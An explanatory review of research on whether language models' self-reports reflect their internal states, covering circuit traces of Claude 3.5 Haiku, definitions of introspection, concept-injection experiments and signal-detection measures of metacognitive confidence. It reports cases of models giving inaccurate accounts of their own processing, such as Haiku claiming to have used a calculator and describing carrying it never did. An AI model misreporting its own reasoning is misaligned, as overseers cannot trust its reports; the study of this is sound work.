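# Measuring Whether Language Models' Self-Reports Track Their Internal States

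## What a language model's self-report is and why it may not describe the model

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time by predicting what should come next. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models, and people often ask them whether they know an answer, how sure they are, or how they worked something out. The reply is a self-report, a statement by the model about its own knowledge, uncertainty or processing. Models write self-reports as fluently as any other text, but a self-report may have little to do with what went on inside the model. Researchers have only recently had the tools to check whether the two match.

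*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares one such report with a trace of the processing it was meant to describe. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9, the method children learn at school.

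The trace showed two calculations running side by side. One added rough sizes, so that something near 36 plus something near 60 made something near 92. The other used only the last digits and what amounts to a memorised addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The reply was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but the trace showed no carrying. The tens digit came from the rough estimate.

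The trace comes from a method that replaces part of the model with a more readable stand-in, built from 30 million units called features, and follows how the features influence one another. Lindsey and colleagues say it gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does. The last-digit path has further support. The same 6-and-9 feature is active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and when the team replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998. The evidence that the model does not carry is weaker, because a partial method could have missed the carrying.

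### How a model turns text into words, and learns to talk about itself

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers. Some parts of a layer move information between positions in the text (attention), and others work on one position at a time. Each layer adds its result to the list it received. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives this, slightly simplified, as hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Fₙ(hₙ₋₁), where hₙ is the list after layer n and Fₙ is what that layer computes. The numbers in these lists are the model's activations, and "internal state" here means the pattern they form while the model processes a text.

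After the last layer, the model converts the final list into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities. Token i gets probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is its logit. If there were only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

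Haiku had finished the addition by the time it wrote its explanation, but attention could still access the activations at the earlier positions where the addition had happened. The model could therefore, in principle, use information from the calculation in its explanation, but whether it does has to be tested.

Language models learn to describe themselves in two phases of training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside its layers, until it predicts the next token well over a huge body of human writing. A lot of that writing consists of people describing their own minds. Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) that it gives models "a playbook for acting like introspective agents", whether or not they are introspective. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant,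 usually with example dialogues, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for answers that a program can check.

Post-training can sharply change what a model writes about its own knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku an unfinished sentence, without the usual chat format, about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Haiku completed the sentence with "pickleball". In its assistant role, the same model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

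Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why, in the arithmetic case, the model's explanation need not match the method it used. The model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it learns to do sums "in its head" without such examples and develops its own methods.

### Instruments for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes on Olmo-3-7B, a model with public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. While the model did multi-digit addition, the probes could detect whether a column had a carry coming in. At least one language model's activations therefore contain carry information, which is a reason for some caution about Haiku.

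But a property can be readable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Dalton then swapped activations between pairs of sums that differed in whether a column received a carry, to see whether the model would continue as though the carry had changed. In 64 pairs, it never produced the complete answer that the change implied. A more elaborate method, which learns what part of the activations to swap, succeeded 1.6% of the time on an early checkpoint and 12.5% on the final one. The model may not use these carries, or the swaps may have been made in the wrong place, and Dalton's results don't show which.

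A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to push its processing in some direction. Lindsey, for example, made a vector for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control prompt.

The logit lens applies the model's last step, the conversion into logits, to the activations of an earlier layer. This roughly indicates which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. In early layers the result is often gibberish, because the activations are not yet in the format that the last step requires.

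### What a report can be about, and how to check it

A self-report may be about the model's knowledge, its confidence, or its current processing. These reports get harder to check, roughly in that order.

One can check a model's claim to know something by asking the question and marking the answer. In Haiku, one can also examine the internal features involved. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are active by default, and "known answer" features that suppress them when the question is about, say, the basketball player Michael Jordan. When the team increased the activity of the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model stopped declining to answer and named a sport, sometimes chess.

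The same circuit can also lead a model to claim knowledge it lacks. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, apparently because the model recognised his name. A model that recognises a name usually has the answer too, but in this case it did not.

A model's stated confidence can be judged by two standards, which are easily confused. The first is calibration, which means that about 80% of the answers the model calls 80% certain should be right. The second is whether the stated confidence matches the probability the model assigned to its answer, which one can compute from the logits. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that confidence in words, confidence as a number and token probabilities measure different things, and that models that put their confidence into words mostly overstate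 it. Even good calibration doesn't establish much about whether a model is reporting its internal state. The model might have learned from its training text that questions about obscure treaties are hard, and express doubt about them for that reason rather than because of its own uncertainty.

Reports about processing are the difficult case, since nobody can check them from outside the model. Researchers have two ways around this. One is to trace the computation, though the trace will have gaps, and compare it with the report. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also uses the results of such procedures as the correct answers when training a model to explain itself. The other way is to create the state themselves, for instance by adding a steering vector, so that they already know what it is.

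Sometimes the setup alone shows that a self-report is false. Asked for the cosine of 23423, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. Lindsey and colleagues found no evidence of the calculation in its activations, and the model seems to have guessed. For the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote did match the computation traced in its activations, which included finding the square root of 64.

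### Why a true report may still be uninformative

If the trace had shown that Haiku did carry the 1, its explanation would have been true. But Haiku would very likely have given the same explanation either way, because it learned to explain addition from people who carry the 1. A listener would therefore have learned nothing about the model from the explanation.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives an even simpler example. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is correct (a transformer is the layered design described above), but it may write this only because its developers trained it to, without inspecting anything about itself.

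Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a grounded report from a trained artifact. A report is grounded if a change in the state it describes would change the report through a route inside the model. It is a trained artifact if its wording comes from training and does not depend on the current state. Formal definitions add further requirements, for example that the model must not simply infer its state from its own earlier words, but dependence on the state is the central one.

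A report can be grounded in the state it describes and still be wrong. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too high still responds to the weight of the flour. Similarly, a model whose stated confidence is always too high may still state higher confidence when it has better reason to be confident.

A self-report can be both trained and grounded, since all of a model's behaviour comes from training. Haiku's reply about Batkin is a product of post-training, but the experiment with the "known answer" features showed that it also depends on the model's state at that moment. That state seems to be closer to "I recognise this name" than to "I have this answer", so even this grounded reply describes it only loosely. A self-report is a trained artifact only when the model's current state makes no difference to it.

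One reply can contain both verified and unverified claims. When Lindsey added a vector representing all-caps text to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed an injected thought, the model reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting. It also said that the thought stood out unnaturally. Lindsey counts the detection and the naming as verified and the rest as possible embellishment. Each claim needs its own test, so a reply may need several.

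### People who explain their choices by the wrong causes

Psychologists found this problem in people long before language models existed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about position directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

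In another experiment 81 students memorised word pairs, among them "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, here the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students explained themselves by writing that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mother uses it. On direct questioning about a third agreed that the word pairs had probably had an effect, which sounds like some insight. Nisbett and Wilson then divided the number who reported an influence by their estimate of the number actually influenced. For the eight words the ratio ran from 0 to 244%, so the students' yeses had little to do with where the influence was. (Later methods separate sensitivity, d′, from the readiness to say yes, the criterion; and in blindsight the puzzle runs the other way, with patients who deny seeing things they respond to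 correctly.)

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions using theories about what usually causes what. Softness, for example, is a more plausible reason to like a stocking than its place on the table. People's reports are correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only read a description of an experiment made much the same mistakes as the participants. Haiku's schoolbook explanation of how it adds closely resembles these reports, though Haiku took its theory from text. Lindsey told Scientific American that people may not really know how they do mental arithmetic either.

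The 1977 paper has had critics ever since. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some subjects may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called their review of earlier research selective and argued that similar answers from subjects and outside observers do not show that subjects lack access. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* notes that Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and what their current sensations are; they doubted reports of causes. By that division, asking a model how it added two numbers is about the least promising question, and asking whether something is present in its processing right now might go better.

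Newer evidence is more favorable to human self-reports, even those about the causes of behavior. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) examined choices between options with several attributes and found that people often knew how they had chosen. Their reports were more accurate than those of informed observers, which Nisbett and Wilson's account does not predict.

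## Conditions proposed for a self-report to count as grounded

So far, a grounded self-report has meant one that would change, through a route inside the model, if the state it describes changed. Some researchers would accept a weaker condition, while others want evidence that the model represents its own state before reporting it. Most of them write about "introspection" rather than grounding, but much of their disagreement is about which routes from a state to a report should count.

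Three cases help distinguish the proposals. In the first, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake, and the person correctly says they have a fever. In the second, a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating some of its neurons so that it tends to say "love". The question leads the model to begin "I am thinking about", and the stimulation leads it to finish with "love". In the third, a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm of a list of activations (its overall size, the square root of the sum of squares) passes a threshold.

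### Any causal link

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose the most permissive condition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this definition lightweight because it drops the traditional claims that introspection is immediate and that it gives people access to their own minds that nobody else has. Some accounts of human introspection drop these claims too. If people explain themselves with the same theories they apply to others, as Nisbett and Wilson thought, it seems unfair to hold models to a higher standard.

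Comșa and Shanahan applied the definition to two replies from Google's Gemini models. In the first, the model wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process in six steps. The last step included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Other steps can be read more charitably, since "thinking about" elephants might correspond to activations that represent features of elephants. But imitation of human writers explains the description much better than any link to the model's processing, so they do not count it as meeting the definition.

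The second reply was about sampling temperature, a setting T that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The program divides each logit by T before applying softmax. For the earlier pair of tokens with logits of 2 and 0, the likelier token has a probability of 0.98 at T = 0.5, 0.88 at T = 1, and 0.79 at T = 1.5. Whoever runs the model chooses T for each call, so the model can't have learned the current value in training.

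When asked outright, Gemini Pro 1.0 mostly denied having a temperature. It did better when it first wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged the temperature from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer. They meant it as an illustration and did not measure how often the model was right.

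The thermometer case also counts under this definition, since the fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report. The "love" case counts too, and the program counts if the alterations cause the norm to exceed the threshold.

### More than an outsider could learn as cheaply

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) raise the thermometer case as an objection to that definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Intuitively, a person who reads a thermometer isn't introspecting. A further, practical worry is that if a model learns about itself only by reading its own text, anyone else could read the same text, so the self-report is worth no more than an outside evaluator's opinion.

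One proposed condition is privileged access. Under this condition, a model introspects when it gets information about its internal states more reliably than a third party without special knowledge could by any method that uses no more computation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the idea with hunger. Other people have to infer that you are hungry from your face, your words or physiological measurements, but you don't.

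Song and colleagues then repeated the temperature experiment with four newer models from OpenAI and Google. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Every model nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one. In a second study, the models judged both their own sentences and those of other models, and did no better than chance on either. The first study is more informative because it shows that the answers followed the style the prompt had asked for. The second result could reflect either a lack of privileged access or a general inability to judge temperature.

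Sampling temperature may also be a poor thing to ask about. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that temperature acts on the model's output after the model has computed it. To detect the temperature, a model would have to compare its predictions with the words actually sampled.

Under Song and colleagues' definition, the thermometer case fails because anyone in the room can read the thermometer. "Love" passes, at least against an outsider who sees only the conversation, since nothing in the question suggests love. The threshold program is harder to classify because an outsider who can read the activations could obtain the same norm with as little computation, but one who has only the text could not. Song and colleagues do let the outsider use probes, provided the computation is counted. They add in a footnote that very efficient access to a single neuron's value intuitively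 shouldn't qualify, because such a state is too low-level. A norm seems about as low-level.

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) mentions that the comparison is also hard to make precise for systems that people can copy. An outsider with an exact copy of the model can run any computation the model runs. Researchers therefore have to limit the outsider's resources, for example by withholding computing power or details of the training, and the verdict may depend on the limit they choose.

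### Four criteria, the last of them unproven

The "love" case comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, where Lindsey sets four criteria for a report to demonstrate introspective awareness. Three of them are that the report must be accurate, that it must be grounded in the state it describes, and that the state must influence it internally, not through text the model has already produced. A model that users have tricked into breaking its rules might infer this from its own odd replies, and a model steered towards one subject might notice after a few sentences that it keeps returning to it. Neither report would meet the requirement of internal influence. The thermometer case fails for much the same reason, since the person learns their temperature by reading the thermometer.

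The self-report "love" meets these three criteria, but the model could give it without registering that it was thinking about love until the word appeared. Lindsey therefore adds a fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, which requires the model to represent the state as a state of its own ("a thought about love", as opposed to just love) before or while it writes the report.

Lindsey had only indirect evidence of such a representation and calls this an important limitation. Lindsey asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought, rather than what it was thinking about. An impulse to say "love" does not in itself produce the word "yes", so Lindsey argues that the model must have registered something about the impulse, perhaps only that it was unusual in that context. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) later applied the same four criteria and favoured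 a "functional metacognitive interpretation", in which the model processes information about its internal state, and regulates whether to express it, before it answers. That is closer to the fourth criterion than a bare "yes", but processing between the state and the answer need not represent the state as the model's own.

The threshold program prints its message without having produced any earlier text, and the message is not a direct translation of the injected concept. The four criteria don't settle whether crossing a threshold amounts to registering a fact about oneself.

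### Correct reports that bypass the state

The usual test for grounding is to change the state and see whether the report changes with it. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that the intervention may change the state and, by a separate path, also change the report. The report is then correct even though it doesn't depend on the state.

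Suppose researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on selected examples) to take risks, and it then describes itself as risk-seeking. The training may have produced both a taste for risk and a separate stored belief that "I am risk-seeking". In that case, the model would still report the taste even if it vanished. A vector for "bread" may likewise make a model say that it is thinking about bread simply because the vector makes it talk about bread. Morris and Plunkett give the human example of someone who has read about the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. That person may correctly guess that they are using the heuristic without having noticed themselves doing so.

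*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests a possible explanation for the risk-seeking case. A model trained on text about Spider-Man can use one stored description of him to predict both what he would do and what he would say he values, without introspecting. A fine-tuned model might likewise use a stored description of the assistant character, such as "the assistant likes risks", both to make choices and to describe itself. The self-report would then depend on something inside the model, but not on the process that makes the choices.

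Lindsey found that models sometimes detect an injected concept. Morris and Plunkett at first thought this result escaped the problem, because an "all caps" vector has nothing to do with the idea of being injected and so, they reasoned, could lead to a "yes" only through the state it creates. A reader offered another explanation, using an analogy. Someone bets a playwright $1,000 that they can't work the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. The play has a scene in which a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks what the patient feels, so the playwright has the patient say yes and then describe an aardvark. Similarly, an injected concept might lead a model to say "yes" only because that answer lets it mention the concept.

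Morris and Plunkett conceded that this was possible. Lindsey then tried a prompt that told the model to name any concept it liked if it detected no injection, so that answering "no" would give it an equal opportunity to name the injected concept. The results were similar. They count against the playwright explanation, though the critic still wanted more experiments before ruling out other bypasses.

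### Privileged access without second-order computation

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that the report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone would reveal. This definition is simpler than the one Song and colleagues use. The second is second-order computation, which means that the model must produce the report from representations about its first-order, task-related representations. An example of a second-order representation is "my answer was produced by guessing".

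The first condition does not imply the second, because everything a language model does depends on its activations. Its judgement of whether a review is favourable depends on them, yet nobody concludes from this that the model is introspecting on its representation of sentiment. Similarly, a model asked to predict a property of its own answer could compute the answer and report the relevant property. An outsider with only the prompt couldn't do this, but the model could do it without representing its own processing.

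Singh and colleagues compare this with reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Language models certainly use their activations, but it is an open question whether they also have anything like descriptions of them.

A threshold program could produce accurate self-reports without genuine self-monitoring. Suppose that injecting a vector raises the norm of a model's activations, and that a high norm makes the model more likely to say "my activations were altered". The report would be accurate and would depend on the alteration through a process inside the model. It could also match the report of a genuine self-monitor on every trial, in which case counting correct answers would not distinguish the two mechanisms. Researchers need experiments in which the mechanisms would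 produce different answers, and ultimately they need evidence about the model's internal organisation.

To specify what that evidence should look like, Singh and colleagues borrow a challenge from the philosopher William Ramsey. A bimetallic strip bends as it warms, but calling the bend a "representation" of temperature adds little unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. By the same reasoning, a feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the model should use it, for instance to hedge an answer. The feature should also be separable from whatever triggers it. If it is supposed to represent an intervention, researchers can vary the intervention and the activation norm independently and see which one the feature follows.

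They admit that none of this would be conclusive and that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Even passing their own experiment, in which a model must tell injected concepts from ones suggested in the prompt, would not be enough to meet the condition. This is a weakness in the proposal, because experimenters can do little with a condition that no available test can establish.

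Geiping avoids the problem by leaving the mechanism out of the conditions. The reported state must exist independently of the report, and someone with full access to the model must be able to verify it. The state must not be visible in the model's text, and natural changes in it must change the report even if the visible input stays the same. For example, a model might report which of 256 subnetworks in a given layer ranked highest for a certain word. Geiping calls the ability to report such states proprioception, after the sense of where one's limbs are. These requirements are close to plain grounding, and researchers can check all of them.

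### Philosophical objections and the functional reply

Some philosophers doubt that any such condition is enough. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that introspection takes time and needs a subject who persists through it. A chat model processes each turn separately, perhaps in a different data centre, and only the transcript that the program feeds back in connects the turns. Such a transcript can be full of reflection without anyone having reflected, as a fictional character's diary can.

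Comșa and Shanahan had noticed a version of this problem, which is that any model given the transcript of another model's conversation would continue as if it had taken part. They therefore had the model write its sentence and its self-report in one reply. Zakharova acknowledges the counterargument that a subject that exists only for a single pass through the model might still introspect, so the objection seems strongest against reports about earlier turns.

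Zakharova's second argument is that introspection rules out mistakes about whose state is being reported. I can be wrong about whether I am hungry, but when I introspect, it makes no sense to wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. A model that infers its temperature from a paragraph could mistake another model's temperature for its own, because it would reason the same way about a paragraph from either model. The argument is convincing for the temperature case but much weaker when researchers change a model's activations and leave the text alone, because there is then no public text from which to infer the change.

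Both arguments set demanding conditions, and the functional reply defines introspection by what the process does. The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish say that a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its ongoing behaviour. They exclude a scientist who learns about their own mind from brain scans. Zakharova answers that the definition is too broad because it would include a network of thermostats that monitors its own states, adjusts the heating and sends reports to a phone. One could object that thermostats have no mental states, but the same monitoring process might occur in a system that has them, so the process can't be what makes that system introspective.

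Uncertainty about whether a model has a lasting subject may be a good reason to be careful with the word "introspection", but it is a weaker reason to doubt the measurements. Researchers can test whether a report varies with an internal state without deciding whether such a subject exists. A thermostat's report of the room temperature is useful because it varies with the temperature.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* raises a difficulty for measurement. Models learn the word "I" mostly from text that people wrote. A model doesn't need information about its own states to predict how a Reddit user will continue describing their mental imagery, and a chat with an assistant looks much like a Reddit thread. A model could therefore have some access to its own states without using it when it writes the assistant's lines. If so, a model's denial is poor evidence that it lacks access.

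### Grounding and conscious experience

A report can be grounded without any accompanying experience. The same essay describes a hypothetical person with "introspective blindsight", who reliably guesses the answers to questions about their own mental processes but has no experience of looking inward. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* leaves open whether this would be introspection, but the guesses could still be grounded if they depended on those processes in the right way.

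Comșa and Shanahan likewise separate what a mental state feels like from the process that leads someone to report it, and they address only the process. They assume that the model in their temperature example had no conscious experience.

Lindsey takes a similar position in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The injection results could arguably be evidence of access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report, but they do not directly address phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experience. How much the results matter depends on one's theory of consciousness. Some higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in it. On those theories, Lindsey's fourth criterion, the one without direct evidence, would be the most important. On theories that tie consciousness to biology,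 meeting all four criteria would have no bearing on whether a model has experiences.

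## Separating sensitivity from bias in confidence ratings

A model that says it is sure of an answer may be good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or it may just say it is sure most of the time. People differ in the same two ways, which psychologists separate using signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions based on unreliable evidence. Textbooks usually explain the theory with judgements simpler than confidence ratings, such as whether a faint tone sounded.

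### Two overlapping distributions and a criterion

Suppose a listener hears noise on every trial and, on half of the trials, a faint tone as well, and answers yes or no to whether there was a tone. The theory represents the listener's internal evidence for a tone as a single number, x, which varies from trial to trial even when the sound is the same. Noise alone therefore sometimes produces more evidence than a tone does. The theory assumes that x follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution on both kinds of trial, with the same spread but a higher mean when there is a tone.

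The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The listener says yes whenever x exceeds a criterion, c. If zero is the midpoint between the means, a positive c makes the listener conservative, meaning they need more evidence to say yes.

An experimenter can't observe x, only the answers. The hit rate H is the proportion of tone trials on which the listener says yes, and the false alarm rate F is the proportion of noise-only trials on which the listener says yes. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, set out how to get from these rates to d′ and c. H is the area of the tone distribution above c, and F is the area of the noise distribution above c. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area below it, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. With the means at d′/2 and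 −d′/2,

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first gives d′ = z(H) − z(F). Adding them gives c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

A listener with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If false alarms start to cost money, the same listener may say yes less often, with H = 0.69 and F = 0.067. c rises to 0.5, but d′ stays at about 2. The proportion of correct answers drops from 84% to 81%, although the listener hears as well as before.

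Lowering c from very high to very low while holding d′ fixed traces a curve of H against F called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). The area under the curve (AUROC) is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the probability that a random tone trial produces more evidence than a random noise trial, which connects yes/no tasks with forced-choice ones. Measuring the area requires several pairs of H and F, rather than the single pair needed to calculate d′, but it avoids the d′ formula's assumption that the distributions of evidence are bell-shaped.

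### One's own correctness as the signal

Now the listener also rates their confidence in each answer. Psychologists call the decision about the tone the type 1 task and the confidence rating the type 2 task. In the type 2 task, the listener tries to detect whether their own answer was right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, classify the four possible outcomes in the same way as before. High confidence in a right answer is a type 2 hit, and high confidence in a wrong one is a type 2 false alarm. Low confidence in a right answer is a miss, and low confidence in a wrong one is a correct rejection.

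Three invented subjects show how sensitivity and bias come apart. Each answers 800 questions and gets 600 right.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident and right (of 600) | 480 | 270 | 420 |
| Highly confident and wrong (of 200) | 80 | 10 | 140 |
| Type 2 hit rate (H₂) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Type 2 false alarm rate (F₂) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| High confidence overall | 70% | 35% | 70% |
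| One-point area | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The last row approximates the AUROC. Each model's H₂ and F₂ give one point on the ROC curve, and joining that point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines leaves an area of 0.5 + (H₂ − F₂)/2 underneath. By this measure, A and B separate their right answers from their wrong ones equally well, though A expresses high confidence twice as often. C expresses high confidence as often as A, but its ratings carry no information about whether its answers are right, because it is right 75% of the time at either confidence level.

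Bias still matters to anyone who uses the ratings. A's high-confidence answers are right 86% of the time, compared with 96% for B, though B has only 280 of them.

Separating sensitivity from bias requires confidence ratings for many separate answers. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, point out that someone with a poor memory and poor insight can give the same high rating on a general memory questionnaire as someone with a good memory and good insight. Asking a model how reliable it is overall has the same weakness.

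### Why correlations and type 2 d′ mislead

An obvious way to score confidence ratings is to correlate them with accuracy. Researchers have often used phi, which is the ordinary correlation with right answers and high confidence coded as 1, and wrong answers and low confidence coded as 0. A scores 0.38 on phi and B scores 0.36. Another popular measure, gamma, is calculated from all pairs of one right and one wrong answer with different ratings. It is the proportion of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating, minus the proportion in which the wrong answer does. A scores 0.71 on gamma and B scores 0.88, so B looks clearly better on this measure.

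The counts alone don't show which measure is misleading, and it could be the one-point area. Holding an observer's evidence fixed and changing only their readiness to express confidence helps show which it is. Suppose d′ is 2, c is 0, and confidence is high whenever x is more than a certain distance from c. For a distance of 1, Maniscalco and Lau calculate a type 2 hit rate of 0.59 and a false alarm rate of 0.14. The other rows follow from the same model.

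| Distance needed for high confidence | H₂ | F₂ | Phi | Gamma | Type 2 d′ | One-point area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.42 | 0.66 |

Every measure changes across the three rows, although the evidence is the same in each. This includes the one-point area, so the tie between A and B is only as reliable as that rough measure. Fleming and Lau describe an extreme case, someone so shy or humble that they rate every answer low. Their ratings can't correlate with anything, however much insight they have. Fleming and Lau also cite simulations by Masson and Rotello in which gamma was affected by this kind of bias, so researchers could mistake a difference in bias between two groups for a difference in insight.

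Type 2 d′, calculated as z(H₂) − z(F₂), does not remove bias from confidence ratings, although the same formula removes it from the type 1 task. It gives 1.09 for A and 1.52 for B. The formula works only if the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers both follow bell curves of equal spread. Galvin and colleagues showed that this is impossible when the type 1 distributions are themselves bell curves of equal spread. The listener says yes only when x is above c, so the evidence behind right yeses is the part of the tone distribution above c, and the evidence behind wrong yeses is the part of the noise distribution above c. Both are cut off at c, and the noise part is concentrated just above it. Fleming and Lau report that Evans and Azzopardi later found, in simulated data, that type 2 d′ shifts with metacognitive bias. The table above shows the same shift.

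### The type 2 ROC

A confidence scale with more than two levels gives more than one point on the curve. With a four-point scale, an experimenter first counts ratings of 2 to 4 as high, then 3 and 4, then only 4. Each split gives a pair of type 2 rates. The three rows of the table above are the pairs one observer would produce this way, and the area under the line through all of them is 0.78. This area no longer depends on which split the observer prefers.

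Fleming and Lau call this area bias-free in theory, but in practice bias still affects it somewhat. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on large sets of human data. When Rahnev recoded people's ratings to make them more or less confident, the average area rose with confidence by about 0.51 standard deviations (Cohen's d). This may be partly because real scales have few levels, so the straight lines between the points cut off different amounts of the curve.

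A bigger problem is that the area depends on how well people do the task. Someone who guesses every answer can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones, because the right ones are right only by chance. The observer with d′ = 2 gets 84% of trials right and has an area of 0.78. On a harder task with d′ = 1, the same observer gets 69% right and the area falls to 0.65, even though the confidence criteria are unchanged and the observer makes the best possible use of the evidence in both tasks. In Rahnev's data, the area was much larger for easy trials than for hard ones (Cohen's d = 2.29).

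A researcher who compares two subjects of different ability, or a large model with a small one, may mistake a difference in task performance for a difference in self-knowledge. One remedy is to adjust the difficulty for each until both are right equally often.

### Meta-d′ and metacognitive efficiency

Maniscalco and Lau (2012) introduced the other remedy, a correction, in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*. For an ideal observer, d′ and c determine the type 2 ROC. One can therefore work backwards from a subject's actual type 2 ROC to the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce it, which is called meta-d′. Since meta-d′ is in the same units as d′, dividing it by d′ gives a ratio called metacognitive efficiency, for which 1 is ideal. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the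 decision and the rating.

The fit goes as follows.

1. Count how often the subject gave each confidence rating, separately for each combination of stimulus and answer.
2. Calculate d′ and c from the answers alone, and divide c by d′. This relative criterion shows how far the subject leans towards yes or no.
3. Imagine an ideal observer with an unknown sensitivity m and the same relative criterion. Its own criterion is then k₁ = m × c/d′. For a scale with K levels, give it K − 1 confidence criteria on each side of k₁.
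4. Pick values for m and the confidence criteria, and calculate how probable each rating is. Write Φ(x) for the area of a standard bell curve below x. For a correct yes, the probability of rating y is [Φ(kᵧ₊₁ − m/2) − Φ(kᵧ − m/2)] / [1 − Φ(k₁ − m/2)], where kᵧ is the lower edge of rating y and the top rating has no upper edge.
5. Multiply the logarithm of each probability by the matching count from step 1 and add up the results. Search for the values that make this sum as large as possible while keeping the criteria in order.
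6. The best-fitting m is meta-d′. Divide it by d′.

The division in step 4 limits the calculation to trials with a particular answer. Accuracy therefore affects the calculation only through the relative criterion, and meta-d′ comes from the ratings.

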